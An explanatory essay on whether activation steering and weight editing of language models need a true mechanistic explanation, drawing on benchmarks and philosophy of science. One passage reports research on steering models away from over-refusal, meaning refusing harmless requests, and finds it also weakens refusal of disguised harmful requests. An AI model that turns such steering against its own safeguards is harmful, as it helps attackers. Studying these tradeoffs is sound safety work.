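# Whether successful model steering and editing require a true mechanistic explanation

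## Steering, editing and the question of explanation

Steering and editing change a trained language model's behavior by acting on its internals rather than its prompt or training data. Steering alters the numbers that pass through the model while it runs, and editing rewrites some of its stored weights. Both are methods of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers often publish a method with an explanation of why it works. In several cases the method has held up better than the explanation, which raises the question of whether a true explanation was necessary for the method to succeed.

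The question would hardly arise for ordinary software, because a programmer wrote the parts and can say what each one does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of language models design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

### Inside a transformer

The models in question are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3), and the model converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication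 channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and the stream does no processing of its own.

Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each position it can draw on and copies a weighted mixture of what the stream holds there. When a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", heads can carry information about the tower forward to the last word, where the model makes its prediction. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts the result through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that MLP layers often retrieve factual knowledge,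 which is why people who edit facts usually target these layers.

If one leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, the vector h at layer ℓ is simply the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to ℓ

This sum makes steering possible. Adding a vector at layer 15 is arithmetically the same as having an extra component write to the stream at that point. Later layers process the total, whatever its source. Elhage and colleagues observe that information in the stream persists unless a later layer removes it.

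The stream is also crowded. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons. The stream's coordinates also have no built-in meaning, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same behaviour. So if the stream carries something like "this request is harmful", there is no reason to expect it in one coordinate. It may lie along a direction that combines many coordinates, and steering methods look for such directions.

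### How steering works

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop agreeing with users who are wrong, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. The usual recipe starts from contrasting prompts. One way to make them, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) sets out, is to take a multiple-choice question and produce two versions of it, one ending in the answer that shows the behaviour and one ending in the answer that does not. The developer runs both versions through the model, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, and does this for many questions. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

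v = (mean of h over prompts that show the behaviour) − (mean of h over prompts that do not)

While the model generates text, a small piece of code replaces h with h + αv at the chosen layer. A positive α steers the model towards the behaviour, a negative α steers it away, and a larger absolute value of α strengthens the effect.

For example, suppose the stream has only two dimensions. Two sycophantic prompts give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2), and two non-sycophantic prompts give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with mean (1, 1). Then v = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). A new prompt gives h = (0, 2), and the developer sets α = −0.5 to reduce sycophancy. The steered activation is h + αv = (0, 2) − (1.5, 0.5) = (−1.5, 1.5). The dot product with v, which measures how far an activation lies along that direction, falls from 0×3 + 2×1 = 2 to −1.5×3 + 1.5×1 = −3.

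Whether the model then flatters its users less depends on what the later layers do with (−1.5, 1.5), which the calculation doesn't cover. Suppose the first coordinate tracks agreement with the user, but the second tracks prompt length, because the sycophantic examples were longer. Subtracting v would then lower both. The developer might see sycophancy drop and conclude that v is "the sycophancy direction", even though a quarter of v's total (1 out of 3 + 1) reflects length. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) treats this as a central problem in steering, because contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax, answer format or framing as well as in the intended concept, and the vector may encode those differences instead.

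A control vector guards against a cruder mistake, which is crediting the direction for an effect that any push of that size would have. In the example the push has length √(1.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.58. The vector (0.5, −1.5) has the same length but leaves the dot product with v unchanged at 2. If adding it reduced sycophancy just as much, the reduction could not be credited to the direction of v. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of matched length as controls, and fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before looking at any of the test answer formats, so that nobody can tune the intervention to the test. Such a control would not catch the length problem, because v does outperform a random direction there, even though it also carries some unrelated content.

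Versions of the method differ in how much data they use and where they intervene. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares the common ones. Activation Addition takes a single pair of prompts and adds the resulting vector at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position during generation. Inference-Time Intervention aims to make the model more truthful, and changes the outputs of attention heads instead of the full residual stream.

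### How editing works

A model will normally continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Model editing changes some of the weights so that it produces "Rome" instead. False facts like this are convenient for experiments because the model could not have learned the new answer from its training data. In practical use, the aim is to replace answers that are wrong or out of date.

Editing differs from steering mainly in how long the change lasts. Removing the code that adds αv restores the original model, but an edited model stays edited for every later prompt, including prompts unrelated to the tower. The editor therefore has to choose which of several billion weights to change, and methods such as ROME begin with an experiment meant to show where the model stores the fact. This makes editing look more dependent on an explanation than steering is, because "the model stores this fact here"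 is a claim about the model's internals that could be wrong.

### What a mechanistic explanation claims

Philosophers of science have worked for decades on what makes an explanation mechanistic, mostly with biology in mind. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, the operations of those parts, and their organisation. The heart pumps blood because it has chambers and valves (parts), because the chambers contract and relax while the valves block backward flow (operations), and because these events happen in the right places and order (organisation). Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about mechanisms*, use the terms "entities" and "activities" instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that most writers accept, in which a mechanism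 consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon.

Such an explanation goes beyond a law or a regularity, however exact. Bechtel and Abrahamsen give an example from cell chemistry. In the last phase of respiration, the ratio of oxygen molecules used to produced molecules of ATP (the cell's energy carrier) does not exceed 1:3. A biologist can use this ratio to make predictions without knowing why it holds. It holds because the main ATP-forming process occurs three times in the chain of reactions that ends in water.

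Applied to a language model, the distinction separates several claims that are easy to confuse. Take a model that refuses harmful requests. "It refuses 95 of these 100 prompts" describes behaviour. "Activations lie further along direction v when it refuses" reports a correlation, which need not be causal. "Adding v makes it refuse more often" is a stronger, causal claim because it rests on an intervention. A mechanistic explanation would have to go further and specify, for instance, which heads carry information about the harmful word to the end of the prompt, which MLP layers turn that information into a component along v, and how later layers convert the component into the words "I cannot help". Barez and colleagues likewise count successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but they warn against taking it for a mechanistic explanation, since the added vector may affect several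 features at once or work through an unintended route.

Matching the model's outputs is no substitute either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful when it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful when its intermediate steps match the model's intermediate activations. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) by using Fourier transforms, where a person would add and carry. A description of the model as adding and carrying would give the right sums but the wrong intermediate steps, so it would be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful.

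Philosophers disagree about how detailed an explanation must be to count as true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each trained model contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can approximate more or less closely. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts, and would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Single neurons and single heads are the obvious candidates for parts, but they tend to respond to several unrelated things. The disagreement matters less here because, on either view, an account can be coarse without being false. Saying that the heart is a pump is true even though it leaves out the valves, whereas saying that the heart heats the blood names an operation that does not produce the circulation.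 Bechtel and Abrahamsen still count the second kind of account as a mechanistic explanation, though an incorrect one, because it appeals to a mechanism, but not one that operates in nature. The accounts that cause trouble for steering and editing are incorrect in this way, because they name one place or route while the intervention works through another.

### Three readings of "requires"

Successful steering or editing might require a true mechanistic explanation in three senses. People might need the explanation to find a method that works, to make the method work, or to justify trusting it beyond the cases tested. Writers do not always say which they mean, and the claim may hold in only some of these senses.

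Finding a steering vector by difference of means requires two sets of prompts and a way of scoring the results, but no knowledge of what goes on at layer 15. Researchers often choose even the layer by search. Barez and colleagues describe how Arditi and colleagues, looking for a vector that controls refusal, tried different layers and token positions and kept the candidate that performed best. Still, somebody had to think of adding vectors, and it helped to suspect that models represent concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues regard this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. A rough idea of this kind can start a fruitful search even if it falls well short of explaining any particular behaviour. To learn whether a false idea can do so equally well, we would have to look at how actual methods were developed.

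If steering reduces sycophancy, some mechanism inside the model produces the reduction, but nobody has to know what that mechanism is for the method to work. Hearts pumped blood long before anatomists understood them, and adding αv to the activation h gives the same result whatever the developer believes about the steering vector v. In this narrow sense, steering clearly doesn't require a true explanation. The requirement is more plausible in a looser sense, because developers rely on explanations when they adjust a method. A developer whose vector stops working in Spanish will try a different layer, a larger α or new prompts depending on what she thinks the vector does. If she is wrong, she may waste a lot of time or settle for a worse vector than she could have had.

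The case for explanation looks strongest when people need to trust a model. Suppose that the steering vector worked in 480 of 500 test conversations, and that a hospital now wants to use the model with patients. The tests support a prediction about similar conversations, but patients will also bring different ones, and Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often degrade on tasks related to, but distinct from, the tasks they were derived from. A vector that stops working also raises no error. Someone who knew which components the vector acts through could at least check whether the same components are involved in the new conversations. Barez and colleagues see the greatest need for mechanistic methods where a guarantee must hold beyond the inputs evaluated, or where someone has to verify that a model lacks a capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one.

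Even so, trust may not require an explanation. Wider testing can also extend the range of cases in which trust is reasonable, and explanations themselves rest on finite evidence. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which one team explained how small networks learn group operations (a family of problems in algebra), a second team found that explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete. They also leave open whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if another method could guarantee safety. How good an explanation has to be depends on what it is used for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a low-fidelity account may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system may call for a much more precise one.

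One can therefore consistently hold that the developer needed no explanation to find or run her vector, and that the hospital should ask for one before relying on the result. Conversely, a particular edit might have been impossible to find without a true insight into the model, yet that insight might add very little reason to trust the edit once it has passed ten thousand varied tests.

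## What counts as success

People who say that an intervention "works" can have quite different standards in mind. Someone might edit a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example. The minimum standard is efficacy, meaning that the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" now produces "Rome". Most people would also want the new answer to survive rewording (generalisation), the Louvre to stay in Paris (specificity), and the model to keep writing normal sentences (fluency). A stricter judge would also check that the model now says the tower is in Italy (propagation) and that the edit holds up on prompts quite unlike the ones the developers used (robustness). In practice, an edit can have some of these properties and lack others, and much of the disagreement over whether steering and editing work is about which properties to measure.

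### Three scores for an edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) defines scores for efficacy, generalisation and specificity. It uses the CounterFact dataset, which gives each true fact a false replacement, some paraphrases of the prompt, and neighbouring subjects with the same true answer. For example, the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower share the answer "Paris". Let p be the probability that the model gives the false answer before the edit, and p* the probability afterwards.

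Rewrite score, on the original prompt: (p* − p) / (1 − p)

Paraphrase score, on reworded prompts: (p* − p) / (1 − p), averaged over the paraphrases

Neighbourhood score, on a neighbouring subject: 1 − |p* − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|)

The first two formulas divide the rise in probability by the largest possible rise. The neighbourhood formula divides the change in probability, up or down, by the largest possible change and subtracts the result from 1, so an edit that leaves the probability for the Louvre unchanged scores 1.

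Suppose that an edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.95 on the original prompt, from 0.03 to 0.60 on a paraphrase, and from 0.02 to 0.30 when the prompt asks about the Louvre. Then:

Rewrite = (0.95 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) = 0.93 / 0.98 ≈ 0.95

Paraphrase = (0.60 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03) = 0.57 / 0.97 ≈ 0.59

Neighbourhood = 1 − |0.30 − 0.02| / (0.5 + |0.02 − 0.5|) = 1 − 0.28 / 0.98 ≈ 0.71

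An average score of 0.75 can still include frequent errors. Here, a score of 0.71 means that a model sampling its answers now places the Louvre in Rome about 30% of the time, up from 2%. Whether that is tolerable depends on who is using the model.

The rewrite score alone separates methods poorly because good ones already score close to 100%. ROME edits one matrix in one MLP layer, and Hase and colleagues report that it averages 99% at its default layer in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The paraphrase score uses prompts that always keep the subject's exact name, so it doesn't test whether the edit holds when a prompt calls the tower something else. The neighbourhood score covers only other subjects, so it would miss an edit that also corrupted what the model says about the tower's height or builder.

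### Facts that should change along with the edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark to test these related facts. If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi to a new team, his league should change too, and probably his country of residence. The benchmark covers 2,000 facts recently added to the database Wikidata, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit.

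The questions fall under six criteria, which the paper illustrates with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling:

- Logical generalisation: the new sibling should now have Prince as a sibling.
- Compositionality I: a question about the profession of Prince's sibling should take the new sibling into account.
- Compositionality II: so should a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
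- Subject aliasing: the edit should hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Preservation: his existing sister should remain his sister.
- Relation specificity: his mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues tested only edits that had passed the simplest test of efficacy, the basic question, and asked only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, average accuracy across the weight-editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, but accuracy on logical generalisation varied widely. For ROME on GPT-J, it was 53.8% on random facts and 5.5% on facts about popular subjects, which have more consequences to get right.

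The result for relation specificity may be the most worrying, because it covers answers about the edited subject that only had to stay the same. With ROME on GPT-2, accuracy on these questions averaged 37.6%. The edit therefore spoiled well over half of these answers, a failure that the neighbourhood score could not have detected.

Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA and found that most were new errors. The model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it avoided answering, for instance by calling the matter unknown, and in 34.5% it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. They conclude that these editing methods mostly make surface-level changes, but testing that conclusion requires examining the model's internals.

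Later papers disagree about which kind of propagation is hardest. *ChainEdit* (2025) names logical generalisation, while *RippleCOT* (2024) names questions that take two steps of reasoning and reports that performance falls further as steps are added. The original data suggest that the answer depends on the method. On GPT-2, ROME did worst on logical generalisation (26.5%). MEND, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes, scored 39.1% on logical generalisation but only 17.0% and 13.6% on the two kinds of two-step question.

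Cohen and colleagues got the best results without editing the model, by putting the new fact at the start of the prompt after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by 29 points on average on LLaMA, and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX.

### Strength against coherence

Steering has an adjustable strength, α, which most editing methods lack, and increasing it tends to make the intervention more effective but the text less fluent. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured this tradeoff in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, using ten simple topics, such as chess, coffee, snow and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts that could fit any of them ("In ten years, I hope to have accomplished"). An intervention succeeded if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. A second language model scored the text for coherence, and the correlation between its scores and human ratings ranged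 from 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text.

Mild steering towards yoga made one model describe a holiday in Costa Rica with yoga retreats, and the response scored 7 for coherence. Stronger steering produced a response that scored 3, about a favourite song called "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" by an artist whose name was the same word repeated. By the success criterion alone, the two responses are equally good. Bhalla and colleagues therefore measured how often each method succeeded while keeping the text within its normal range of coherence. The two best methods generally did so about 50% and 60% of the time. Both convert an activation into scores over the model's vocabulary, raise the score of a chosen word, and convert the result back into an activation. Steering vectors, linear probes and sparse autoencoders (separate networks that break an activation down into many features, only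 a few of which are active at once) mostly did worse. None of the methods did as well as asking the model to talk about yoga.

### Does steering beat prompting?

That last comparison has become a standard test, since a steering method that loses to a one-line instruction needs some other justification. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran it on a large scale, with 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for relating to the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

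score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency), or 0 if any of the three is 0

A response that scores 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. The yoga song would score 0 overall if the judge gave it 0 for fluency, however often it mentioned yoga. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to score it.

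Prompting had the highest average score, 0.894, ahead of several kinds of finetuning (further training on examples of the concept). The best steering method, a learned vector called ReFT-r1, averaged 0.543, and the plain difference of means averaged only 0.239. Increasing the strength lowered the instruction score for every method.

Those rankings are now out of date. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that a prompt shifts activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same αv at every token. Their method, A-PSR, learns how strongly to steer at each token and intervenes at every layer. The table gives AxBench scores for the concepts drawn from layer 20 of each model.

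| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | Wu and colleagues |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | Wu and colleagues |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | Wu and colleagues |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 | Wu and colleagues |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | Wu and colleagues |
| HyperSteer (a network that generates steering vectors) | 0.742 | 1.091 | Heyman and Vandeputte |
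| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 | Heyman and Vandeputte |

FLAS, another method from the same month, moves the activation in several small learned steps instead of one large step. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that it achieved held-out scores of 1.015 on the smaller model and 1.113 on the larger.

Steering can now beat prompting on AxBench, but what this establishes depends on what the benchmark measures. Heyman and Vandeputte find that A-PSR's lead comes from expressing the concept more strongly, and that on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that the benchmark's concepts come from sparse autoencoder features, which are often very narrow, and that its prompts are sampled rather than designed to test particular concepts.

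The low scores are also open to doubt. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched sparse autoencoder features to topics using user-assigned tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. In several topic areas, the features then did about as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. Inaccurate labels therefore probably caused part of the original failure. If a feature labelled "coffee" actually responds to beans, steering with it will score badly on coffee even if it controls beans perfectly. Jørgensen and Hansen also found responses that plainly matched the label but that the judge model scored 0 for the concept.

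Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, widened the criterion instead. Their suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness, and they applied it to 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. A-PSR again expressed concepts more strongly than prompting did. But when they averaged eleven side effects with equal weight, every steering method with higher efficacy than their prompting baseline also caused more side effects. On the smaller model with English prompts, for example, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.11 points, while A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48. A-PSR is the better choice for someone who cares only about the concept. Equal weighting is also a choice, and a developer who never needs the model to do mathematics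 could reasonably give lost mathematical ability zero weight.

The ranking also depends on the kind of behaviour. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compared its own steering method with a short instruction on Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction scored higher on AxBench (0.97 to 0.78), but steering scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful and informative answers (80.3 to 58.7), and on personality traits (83.1 to 75.2). The personality result includes only steering strengths that kept fluency and relevance above 85%, so it also depends on how acceptable output is defined.

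### Side effects outside the usual tests

A method can look precise because nobody has tested it where it is imprecise. Yang and colleagues built their steering methods from English examples and then tried them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Concept expression mostly held up, but relevance to the instruction fell further than in English for 11 of the 13 methods they list for the smaller model, and fluency fell further for 9 of the 13. The difference-of-means vector raised the concept score by 0.31 in both settings, but the loss in fluency grew from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the other languages. A developer who checked only efficacy would have missed that change. By contrast, FLAS, which beats prompting on AxBench, lost more than half its concept gain when the language changed, dropping from 1.06 to 0.47.

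*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, distinguishes three kinds of specificity. The paper studies over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A vector that reduces over-refusal should preserve general abilities such as fluency and arithmetic, refusal of requests that really are harmful, and refusal of harmful requests that someone has disguised. Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models of up to eight billion parameters. Nearly all the methods reduced over-refusal, and general abilities and refusal of openly harmful requests mostly survived. But refusal of disguised requests weakened in every model, even when the researchers had included examples meant to protect it. Disguised requests produce activations close to those of harmless ones, which suggests that a vector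 that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer disguised ones.

Averages can hide a side effect even on a test the developer does run. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a study of social bias, compares steering in pretrained and finetuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the finetuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. Aggregate metrics hid this difference.

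Suppose, for example, that a model completes 100 sentences with 50 stereotyped endings, 30 that contradict the stereotype and 20 that are irrelevant. The bias score is the stereotyped share of the relevant endings, 50/80 = 62.5%. If steering replaces all 20 irrelevant endings with ones that contradict the stereotype, the score falls to 50/100 = 50%, which looks like perfect balance, although the model still produces 50 stereotyped endings. The study proposes the term intervention fidelity for the degree to which an intervention affects a model as intended. It hypothesises that finetuning may entangle unrelated behaviours in the activations.

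### What a control vector rules out

All the measurements so far compare a steered model with an unsteered one, so they can't distinguish the effect of the vector's direction from the disruption that adding any vector of that size would cause. A developer can separate the two by also testing control vectors of the same size.

Suppose a steering vector cuts sycophantic answers from 60% to 35%, and random vectors of the same length cut them to 55% on average. The developer can then attribute about 20 of the 25 points to the vector's direction and the other 5 to the disturbance that random vectors of that length cause on average. She needs several random vectors because a single one might be unusually harmless or damaging. The same comparison helps explain side effects. If the steering vector and the random vectors all lower maths scores by four points, the loss comes from adding a vector of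 that length, whatever its direction, and a purer vector for the concept won't fix it.

Some controls are more demanding than a random direction. Yang and colleagues shuffle the training examples between the two groups before taking the difference of means. The resulting vector comes from the same texts and procedure, but the groups no longer differ systematically in the concept. Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on tasks unrelated to the target. Reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on the vector's direction and would not have come from just any small nudge.

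None of these controls can show that the direction represents the intended concept and nothing else. Xenos and colleagues tested this problem by planting a confound. They built steering vectors for ten AxBench concepts twice, once from a balanced set of examples and once from a set in which about 90% came from a single topic. One version of difference-of-means steering scored 0.565 with the balanced set and 0.306 with the skewed one. The skewed vector pointed largely along the topic direction (a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 would mean the same direction), and removing the topic component raised the score to 0.583. A contaminated vector like this could still outperform a random one, because it contains some of the concept. Comparing the two training sets exposed the contamination, and the researchers made that comparison because they already suspected what might be wrong with the vector.

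### Judging by success alone

Judging a method by its success alone, without relying on theory, still requires somebody to define success. ROME is close to perfect if the rewrite score is the criterion, but poor if the edited fact must also agree with related facts. A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench but loses its clear advantage once mathematics and truthfulness are also counted. Using the simplest score is also a choice, because it effectively gives every side effect a weight of zero. The criterion must also be something people can observe, and sometimes they can't.

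A demanding criterion for success also tests part of an explanation. Suppose an edit makes a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. One explanation is that the edit replaced the model's record of the tower's location, which the model uses whenever the location matters. Another is that the edit only attached the word "Rome" to certain phrases about the tower. Both predict a high rewrite score, but only the first predicts that the model will answer "Italy" when asked which country the tower is in. A developer who requires an edit to pass such tests is therefore checking a prediction of the first explanation, even if she has no interest in explanations.

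But she is checking only part of it. In RippleEdits, putting "Imagine that" before the new fact gave the best propagation without changing any weights. So a new fact can propagate well even if no stored record has changed.

A strict criterion for success need not presuppose any view of the model's internals, because it can come from knowledge of the world. We know from geography that Rome is in Italy, and the rules behind RippleEdits come from relations such as "sibling" and "mother". But nobody can run every possible test, and an idea of how a method works helps in choosing the ones it might fail. Many people would think to test a steered model on disguised requests, because attackers use them, but far fewer would think to rebuild the vector from examples that were 90% about one topic unless they already believed that a difference of means absorbs whatever the examples have in common.

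## How a practical rule differs from an explanation

"To make the model more polite, add v at layer 15" is an instruction, while "adding v at layer 15 makes the model more polite" is a claim about the model. Philosophers of technology hold the two to different standards, even though they seem to express the same knowledge. Mario Bunge complained in *Technology as Applied Science* (1966) that most philosophers had ignored such differences because they mistook technology for a craft that needs no theory.

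### Rules work or fail, laws are true or false

Bunge holds that a law is true or false, whereas a rule is effective or ineffective. *A Formal Theory of Technology?*, by Kornwachs, compares them case by case. For an action A and a desired result B, the law has the form "if A, then B", and the rule is "B per A", meaning "get B by doing A".

| Case | Law "if A, then B" | Rule "B per A" |
|---|---|---|
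| A done, B follows | true | effective |
| A done, B does not follow | false | ineffective |
| A not done, B happens anyway | true | undetermined |
| A not done, B does not happen | true | undetermined |

The last two rows matter most. Physicists accept laws about black holes even though nobody can experiment on one, but a steering vector is neither effective nor ineffective until someone adds it to a model's activations.

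A rule also contains a goal, which a law lacks. Kornwachs's full form is that if you want B, and A produces B, then you should try to achieve B by doing A. The same law is the basis for a second rule, that to avoid B you should not do A. Neither rule follows from the law by logic alone. Even if adding v makes the model polite, leaving v out won't guarantee rudeness, because the model may be polite anyway. Bunge therefore denied that anyone can deduce a rule from a law, and Kornwachs reports that this view still irritates engineers.

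Laws can nonetheless support rules. Bunge calls a rule grounded when known laws explain why it works. His later article, *Ethics and Praxiology as Technologies*, contrasts such rules with the rules of thumb found in arts and crafts. For example, the rule "grease the moving parts" is grounded, since lubricants reduce friction and friction causes wear. A mechanic who understands this also knows not to grease the brake pads, which need friction to work. Someone who had learned only the rule might not know to make that exception. "Add v at layer 15" is ungrounded if the developer found the layer by trying them all, but it may work just as well as a grounded rule within the conditions she tested.

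### Why success does not prove the theory

A rule's success does not prove the theory that inspired it. Bunge rejected the supposed "validating power of action" partly because a theory contains many hypotheses, and an application may depend on only a few of them. A developer might believe that v represents politeness, that the model represents most concepts as directions, and that the model's tone is set at layer 15. Her vector could work if only the first belief were true, or even if v merely overlapped with politeness.

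Practical standards are also looser than scientific ones. An engineer who builds a bridge to carry several times the expected load can rely on a rough theory of stress. Similarly, if a developer needs only a higher average politeness rating, a vector that changes the model's attitude to users and one that makes it write "please" could both meet her standard, and she can't tell from the rating which one she has.

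Finally, practical work rarely isolates the factor that produced the result. For centuries steelmakers could combine sound techniques with magical spells and get good steel, so the steel was no evidence that the spells worked. Steering without a control vector has the same weakness, since adding any vector of that size might have had the same effect. *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes many larger examples from history, in which scientists abandoned successful theories as false.

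If adding v raises politeness and adding control vectors doesn't, the developer still has good evidence that adding v raises politeness in conditions like those she tested. Bunge's objections apply to the further explanation of why it does.

### When a causal claim explains

Not every law can support a practical rule. *Ethics and Praxiology as Technologies* uses an example from sociology, a law that crime rises linearly with unemployment, as a basis for social policy. But if the two rates rise together only because recessions cause both, a programme that gave people jobs during a recession would reduce unemployment without changing the crime rate. A policymaker needs to know how changing one quantity affects the other, not just how the two vary together.

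James Woodward built a theory of explanation on this idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must set X independently of its usual causes, and it can affect Y only through X. In Woodward's view, an explanation lets us answer what-if questions about how the outcome would have differed under other conditions, and a better explanation lets us answer more of them.

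By this standard, "adding v raises politeness" is a causal explanation, though a shallow one. It explains why a steered reply is more polite than the unsteered one would have been, but not why v has that effect. Molière mocked a doctor who said opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". A developer makes the same mistake if she names v "the politeness vector" and then cites the name as the reason it works.

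The strength of the causal claim also depends on what she means by X. If X is the amount of v added to the stream, her code sets X directly, so the claim is well supported. If X is the model's own representation of politeness, adding v counts as an intervention on X only if v affects the outcome through X alone. Suppose v also makes replies longer, and raters find longer replies more polite. The experiment would still support the claim about v, but not the claim about the model's representation.

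A rule, a causal generalisation and a mechanism can therefore be ranked by how many what-if questions they let us answer. "For politeness, add v" lets us answer only one. A causal generalisation with stated limits might be that, on English customer-service prompts, each unit of α up to 4 raises the politeness rating by half a point, text becomes incoherent above 6, and adding v has no effect in Korean. We can answer many questions with this, and anyone can establish it by testing the model from outside. A mechanism would add which later components respond to v and how they change the choice of words, and it might explain why Korean is different. It would also help us predict the effects of untried changes, such as removing one of those components.

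The scale has no natural end. Williams and colleagues contrast mechanistic models with merely descriptive ones, but they also point out that mechanisms nest inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation and be explained in another by the opening and closing of ion channels. Each step in a mechanism is thus a causal generalisation that can be explained further. Williams and colleagues also recommend mapping edge cases and patterns of breakdown, because these constrain hypotheses about the mechanism. A developer who records where her steering vector fails is therefore both improving her rule and collecting evidence for an explanation.

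### Two cases from medicine

Medicine has tested rules of this kind on a large scale. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium salts had calmed ten patients with mania. He had suspected that mania came from an excess of some substance in the body, and had been injecting guinea pigs with uric acid to study the idea. He added lithium because it makes uric acid dissolve more easily. The animals became placid, and he then tried lithium on people.

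Controlled trials from the 1950s onwards established that lithium worked, and US regulators approved it for mania in 1970, even though nobody knew how it affected mood. Researchers still disagree about how it does. The early rule for using lithium lacked limits, which mattered because the effective dose is close to the toxic one, and some early patients died of poisoning. Doctors made the treatment much safer by measuring lithium in the blood, typically aiming for 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre and treating levels above about 1.5 as dangerous.

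Some of the limits did come from knowing a mechanism, but in the kidneys rather than the brain. The kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, so patients who eat very little salt or take certain diuretics retain more lithium. A doctor who knows this can predict when a normal dose will become toxic without knowing what lithium does in the brain. An explanation can therefore make a rule safer even if it doesn't explain why the rule works.

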